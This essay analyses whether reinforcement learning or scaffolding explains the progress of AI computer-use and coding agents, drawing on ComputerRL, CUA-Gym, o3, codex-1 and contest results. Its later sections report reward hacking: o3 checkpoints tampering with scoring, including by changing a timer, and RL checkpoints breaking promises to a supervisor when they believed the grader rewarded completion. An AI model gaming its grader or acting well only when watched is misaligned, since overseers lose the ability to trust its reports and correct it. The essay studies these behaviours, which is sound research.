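*ComputerRL* comes closer to separating the effects of each part of training. Lai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B and measured it on OSWorld after each stage. They first trained it to imitate successful trajectories, mostly from stronger commercial models. In the RL stages, a program checked whether each attempt had completed the task, and the useful actions in successful attempts earned a reward of 1.

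| Stage | All tasks | Tasks spanning several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| After imitation | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| After first RL stage | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| After imitating its own successes | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| After second RL stage | 45.8% | 27.2% |

Imitation added 16.7 points, and the later stages added 13.9. On tasks that span several applications, where planning and recovery should matter most, the later stages multiplied the success rate by 2.5. This fits Tobin's argument better than Deep Research's GAIA results do.

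The fourth stage solves a problem with long RL runs. As training rewards what works, the model's attempts become more alike, which leaves RL less variation to learn from. Lai and colleagues therefore saved successful attempts from throughout the first RL stage and trained the model to imitate a random selection of them. This hardly changed the score, but it made the model's behaviour more varied, so a second round of RL could improve the model further.

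The trained agent also beat Agent S2, a good scaffold that combines general and specialist models. Agent S2 scored 41.4% with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scaffolding still helped a lot, with Agent S2 raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28.0% to 34.5%.

But Lai and colleagues had also given their agent an easier interface. Besides clicking, it could call ready-made commands for common applications, which a language model had helped to write. When they gave GPT-4o the same commands without further training, its score rose from 11.2% to 26.2%. This 15-point gain is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-14B's gain after imitation, so the agent's lead over Agent S2 may come as much from the commands as from RL.

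The main obstacle to more RL of this kind is the supply of tasks that a program can grade. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automated the production of such tasks, building 32,112 of them in 110 environments (94 imitation web applications and 16 desktop programs). For each task, one AI agent prepares the starting state and a correctly finished state. Another writes the grading program without seeing how the first agent worked, so that the grader checks the result rather than a particular way of producing it. The system keeps revising the task until the grader can tell the two states apart.

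Wang and colleagues trained two open Qwen3.5 models with RL on 10,858 of these tasks. WebArena was a held-out test because none of its sites appeared in training.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (35 billion parameters) | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Larger (397 billion parameters) | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

Little of the smaller model's gain came from imitation. Before RL, the team trained it on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it still scored about 53%, no better than before. Unlike Qwen2.5-14B, the smaller model could already use a computer fairly well.

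The gains on WebArena are much smaller, and the larger model's two-point gain could be noise, since the team ran its largest experiments only once. Much of what the models learned seems to be specific to the kinds of software they practised on, which is consistent with CUA's trouble with the HTML editor. In another experiment, the team used imitation instead of RL and found a modest benefit from spreading the same number of examples over 80 environments rather than 10.

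RL also taught the smaller model, without being asked to, to issue several actions at once, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, and its trajectories became 33–45% shorter. It still waited for a new screenshot when the outcome was uncertain, for example after a network request. Wang and colleagues think the limit on steps encouraged this grouping of actions, because faster attempts were more likely to finish. They also point out a weakness in their rewards, which depend only on the final state. An agent that destroys a file and recreates it therefore scores as well as one that edits it cleanly.

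### From Operator to general-purpose models

ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, ran on a new model in the o3 family. Operator was poor at reading long articles, and Deep Research could not fill in forms, so the new model had the tools of both. Edward Sun of OpenAI told Sequoia Capital that the team rewarded the model for completing hard tasks correctly and efficiently. Chu said that nobody told it when to use which tool. To book a restaurant, it might read reviews in the text browser and then open the visual browser to see photographs and available tables.

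According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the new agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, 17.4 points more than Deep Research, and also beat the o3-based Operator on WebArena. It had a new model and more tools, so these gains cannot be credited to joint training alone. The agent still had difficulty picking a date from a calendar menu.

OpenAI later built computer use into its general-purpose models, starting with GPT-5.4, as heise online's *GPT-5.4* reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the model's OSWorld-Verified score as 75.0%, against 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for people. Wang and colleagues list 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Whereas CUA relied only on pixels, GPT-5.4 got its best WebArena-Verified score, 67.3%, by using the page's underlying structure along with screenshots.

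OpenAI reports results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same page shows that a scaffold can still improve safety. On an internal test of harmful behaviour during computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% when OpenAI switched on Auto-review, a safeguard outside the model that can refuse an agent's actions. Astra failed 2.4% of the time without Auto-review and 1.8% with it.

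## o3's use of tools and the coding model codex-1

By the time OpenAI moved Operator to o3 in May 2025, it had used RL to train o3 to use a range of other tools. OpenAI had released o3 on April 16, and it released codex-1, a version of o3 specialised for programming, on May 16. OpenAI's closest comparison between learned and hand-designed strategies comes from programming contests, where o3 beat an older model that had an elaborate scaffold. In the same experiments, however, the scaffold helped the older model more than extra training did.

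### Learning when to use a tool

o3 can search the web, run Python, analyse files and manipulate images while working on a single answer. OpenAI (2025) said at launch that RL had taught o3 when to use tools as well as how. For example, if a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 can look up utility data, write a forecast in Python, plot it and explain the result. It can search again if the first search turns up too little.

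Rewarding a model for correct final answers can teach it when to use a tool, because tools help more on some questions than on others. Suppose a model answers questions about recent electricity demand correctly 20% of the time from memory and 70% of the time with a search. Training then makes it more likely to search on such questions. On simple sums, which it gets right 99% of the time either way, searching brings no extra reward.

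OpenAI increased both RL computation and reasoning time by a further factor of ten while developing o3, and still saw clear gains. Because both increased, o3's scores reflect longer thinking as well as more training. Longer thinking is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI found that o3 outperforms o1 at equal latency and cost.

Tools can change what a test measures. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, o3 scored 98.4% with a Python interpreter, and the smaller o4-mini scored 99.5%. OpenAI warns against comparing these results with those of models without tools. For example, to count the numbers below 1,000 that have some property, a model without tools needs a mathematical argument, while a model with Python can check every number with a few lines of code.

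OpenAI announced that o3 had set a record on SWE-bench Verified "without building a custom model-specific scaffold". The benchmark consists of 500 real software issues, which a model must fix without seeing the tests that grade its work. But in o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) describes an internal scaffold with tools for editing files and debugging, which it used for o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. The announcement therefore means only that OpenAI did not tailor the scaffold to o3.

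OpenAI had used Agentless, an open-source scaffold that takes the model through a fixed series of steps, to test models that preceded o3-mini. So both the training and the model's freedom to choose its next step changed between o1 and o3, as in the comparisons Fulford and Tobin drew.

OpenAI also left out 23 tasks that would not run on its systems, leaving 477. A version of o3 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests scored highest, at 71%. Its score on all 500 tasks would have been between about 68% and 72%, depending on how it did on the missing ones, so the omission matters only when comparing models with similar scores.

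### codex-1 and the scaffold around it

OpenAI made codex-1 by training o3 further with RL on real programming tasks in a variety of environments. According to *Introducing Codex* (2025), the training aimed to make the model follow instructions precisely, write code in the style that human reviewers prefer, and run tests repeatedly until they pass. When a test fails, the model can read the error, change the code and run the test again. A task usually takes 1 to 30 minutes.

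OpenAI reports that codex-1 produces cleaner patches than o3. Because RL had already taught o3 to use tools, this comparison tests the effect of specialising a model for coding. To test whether training works better than scaffolding, OpenAI would have to compare codex-1 with o3 in the best available scaffold, at the same cost. In the benchmarks, OpenAI ran codex-1 at medium reasoning effort with up to 192,000 tokens of context and o3 at high effort with up to 256,000, settings that should favour o3.

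Much of codex-1's behaviour still depends on things outside the model. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment with the user's code and any software the user has specified. At launch, OpenAI cut off internet access before the model started work. Users can also put instructions in text files called AGENTS.md. A file at the top of a project might require the full test suite after every change, while one in the website's folder sets a different naming style. Under a standard system message, codex-1 must obey both files when it edits the website, giving priority to the more deeply nested one if they conflict.

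OpenAI reports that codex-1 gets strong results even without AGENTS.md files or custom scaffolding, so the project-specific instructions seem helpful but optional. The standard system message is harder to separate from the training. OpenAI trained codex-1 to cite files and terminal logs as evidence, and the message sets the format of those citations. The message also includes the line "only committed code will be evaluated", which sounds more like an instruction for training or testing than for a customer's project.

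This overlap and Bolin's remark that the team makes sure the tooling gets used in training both suggest that OpenAI designed the training and the scaffold together. A mismatch between them can hurt performance. In an OpenAI test that asked models to reproduce code changes made by the company's staff, o3 succeeded on 44% of the tasks. o3-mini did poorly, and OpenAI suspects this was because it followed instructions badly and made errors in the format for calling tools.

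### Programming contests: o1-ioi against o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a hand-designed strategy with a learned one. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI trained o1 further with RL on programming problems and added a hand-designed strategy for choosing which solutions to submit, since the rules allowed only 50 per problem.

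The scaffold split each problem into its separately scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 solutions for each subtask. It ran every solution on 256 random inputs, produced by programs the model had written, and grouped solutions whose outputs all matched. It then ranked the groups using test results and a learned estimate of quality. It submitted the top solution from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask. Each submission lowered its group's ranking, so that the scaffold did not use all its submissions on variants of one idea. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier years.

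OpenAI also tested the models in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that rates its users.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 99.8th |

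The additional coding RL raised o1's rating by 134 points. Adding the selection strategy to the same model raised it by another 407, about three times as much. Most of that second gain came from simply rejecting any solution that failed the tests supplied with the problem. But o3 then beat the complete o1-ioi system by 510 points without the hand-designed strategy.

In the live IOI contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, whereas 50 randomly chosen submissions per problem would have averaged 156. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The problems were released after o3's training cut-off, and OpenAI checked that they were not in the training data.

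*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 learned a strategy for checking its solutions. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that tries every possibility, which is slow but easier to get right. It then runs both programs on small inputs, such as strings of up to four letters in OpenAI's example, and compares their outputs. This replaces part of what the human-designed system did and is good evidence that RL can produce useful strategies that nobody wrote into a scaffold.

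The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi is a less clean measure of what RL added over scaffolding, because o3 was a newer model trained with much more RL. o3 also had a small scaffold at the IOI, which sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. A person still chose that rule, though it is far simpler than o1-ioi's.

When OpenAI allowed o1-ioi 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, just enough for gold, without a selection strategy. It could already write enough good solutions but could not reliably pick them out. o3 may have improved at writing solutions, at checking them, or at both. Running o3 with o1-ioi's selection strategy would have shown whether the strategy still helped. OpenAI showed only that o3 could win gold without it.

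Contest problems are also easier to train on than most agent tasks. The whole problem fits in one prompt, a program can grade the solution exactly, and nothing changes while the model is working. Success on them is therefore weaker evidence that the same training will work for tasks like using a shopping site that may show a pop-up, or answering a research question whose sources disagree.

### Scaffolds after o3

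Strategies like o1-ioi's remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built a similar system that generates many solutions, clusters them by behaviour, ranks them and takes turns submitting from different clusters. Without changing the model itself, the system brought OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI, a first for an open-weight model.

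OpenAI's strongest reasoning models had by then solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, with no scaffold built for the event. This fits Brown's prediction that better models make such scaffolds unnecessary, although scaffolding, the older method, still helped a less capable model reach a similar result.

Teams that train models specifically for contests still combine both approaches. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains a model with supervised fine-tuning and RL, then repeatedly refines its solutions at test time.

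Some tasks also need more outside help than a selection strategy can provide. In a simulated attack on an online retailer's network, o3 failed both on its own and with a rough plan, although the plan got it further. It succeeded fairly reliably once OpenAI supplied part of the code. Earlier models sometimes failed to read that code properly. Training had made o3 better at using the help but had not given it the missing knowledge.

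### Does RL carry over to new tasks?

Ashvin Nair, a listed o3 contributor who has since left OpenAI, objects that RL generalises poorly beyond its training tasks. If he is right, end-to-end training would produce specialised models, and each new kind of work would need its own tasks and graders. codex-1 partly fits that description, since OpenAI made it by giving o3, an already capable model, more training for software engineering.

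Some of o3's results support this objection. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, OpenAI reports 18% for o3 and 23% for o1. o1 also still earned the most on a set of software-management tasks, in which the model chooses between proposed fixes. PaperBench has only 20 papers, so the five-point gap could be noise. Even so, o3's large gains in programming contests did not carry over to every long or open-ended task.

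The best reply to Nair's objection is to train on a wider variety of tasks. o3 learned to use many tools, and a version of it improved Operator's scores after little additional training. That shows some transfer, although OpenAI had also reused data from the earlier computer-using model. The CUA-Gym results from the previous section suggest a limit, since RL on thousands of computer tasks brought much smaller gains on unfamiliar websites than on the main desktop test. Nair's objection therefore seems right about narrow training, but it is still unclear how much variety would overcome it.

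### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also generalise in an unwanted way by learning to look for whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 RL run without safety training.

The difficulty is that a model that wants to help its user and a model that wants to please its grader behave identically when both prefer the same thing. The team therefore trained copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents in which the preferences conflict. One copy might learn that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones, while another learned the opposite. If R is the share of solutions with double quotation marks, the gap is

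Δ = logit R(grader likes double) − logit R(grader likes single),

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the user. Using preferences with no right answer makes the test cleaner, because neither choice produces better code.

The grader's influence grew during RL on average across 14 coding evaluations, while the gaps in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If the model had become better at absorbing the documents in general, those gaps would probably have grown too. The grader's influence rose clearly on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two, including realistic agentic coding.

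Højmark and colleagues then used a more important preference. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. The late checkpoint was also the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on what the model thinks the test rewards.

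Exploiting the scoring is a serious problem for a method that optimises a score. For example, codex-1 was trained to run tests until they pass, which could also reward a model for disabling a difficult test unless the grader catches it. According to OpenAI, the evaluation group METR saw o3 checkpoints try to exploit the scoring in roughly 1% of task attempts. In one exercise on making code run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer.

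OpenAI can reply that Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints without the safety training that a released model receives. That training may reduce the problem, but a model that tracks its grader could also learn to behave well only where it predicts it will be graded. Returning to hand-written scaffolds would not avoid the problem, because the models inside them have usually had RL too. Denying the model access to the grader and checking its work with hidden tests would help prevent tampering, but would help less against a model that has correctly inferred what a flawed grader rewards.

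### Better base models as a rival explanation

RL also has to share the credit with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text before any agent training begins. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from this stage. OpenAI published a measure of it for 13 models, the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

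where p is the probability that the model gave to each of N tokens of held-out OpenAI code. Lower values mean better prediction. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, the measure does not depend on the later RL stage.

These data strengthen the case for RL in o3 itself. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to RL. Some of the gain comes from test-time compute, since o3 thinks for longer before it answers, but RL taught it to use that time well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after the pretraining stage. It warns that the held-out sample is small and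 that a change in how models divide text into tokens may distort comparisons with GPT-4 and earlier models.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This makes it much harder to credit recent agents' progress to RL. For example, GPT-5.4 scored almost 28 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the OSWorld-Verified desktop test, but the blog Don't Worry About the Vase dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3, which came between the two.

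Open models give a rough idea of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss have improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). That half includes all advances outside pretraining, such as better data for later training and longer reasoning, so RL on agent tasks accounts for only part of it. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models like OpenAI's.
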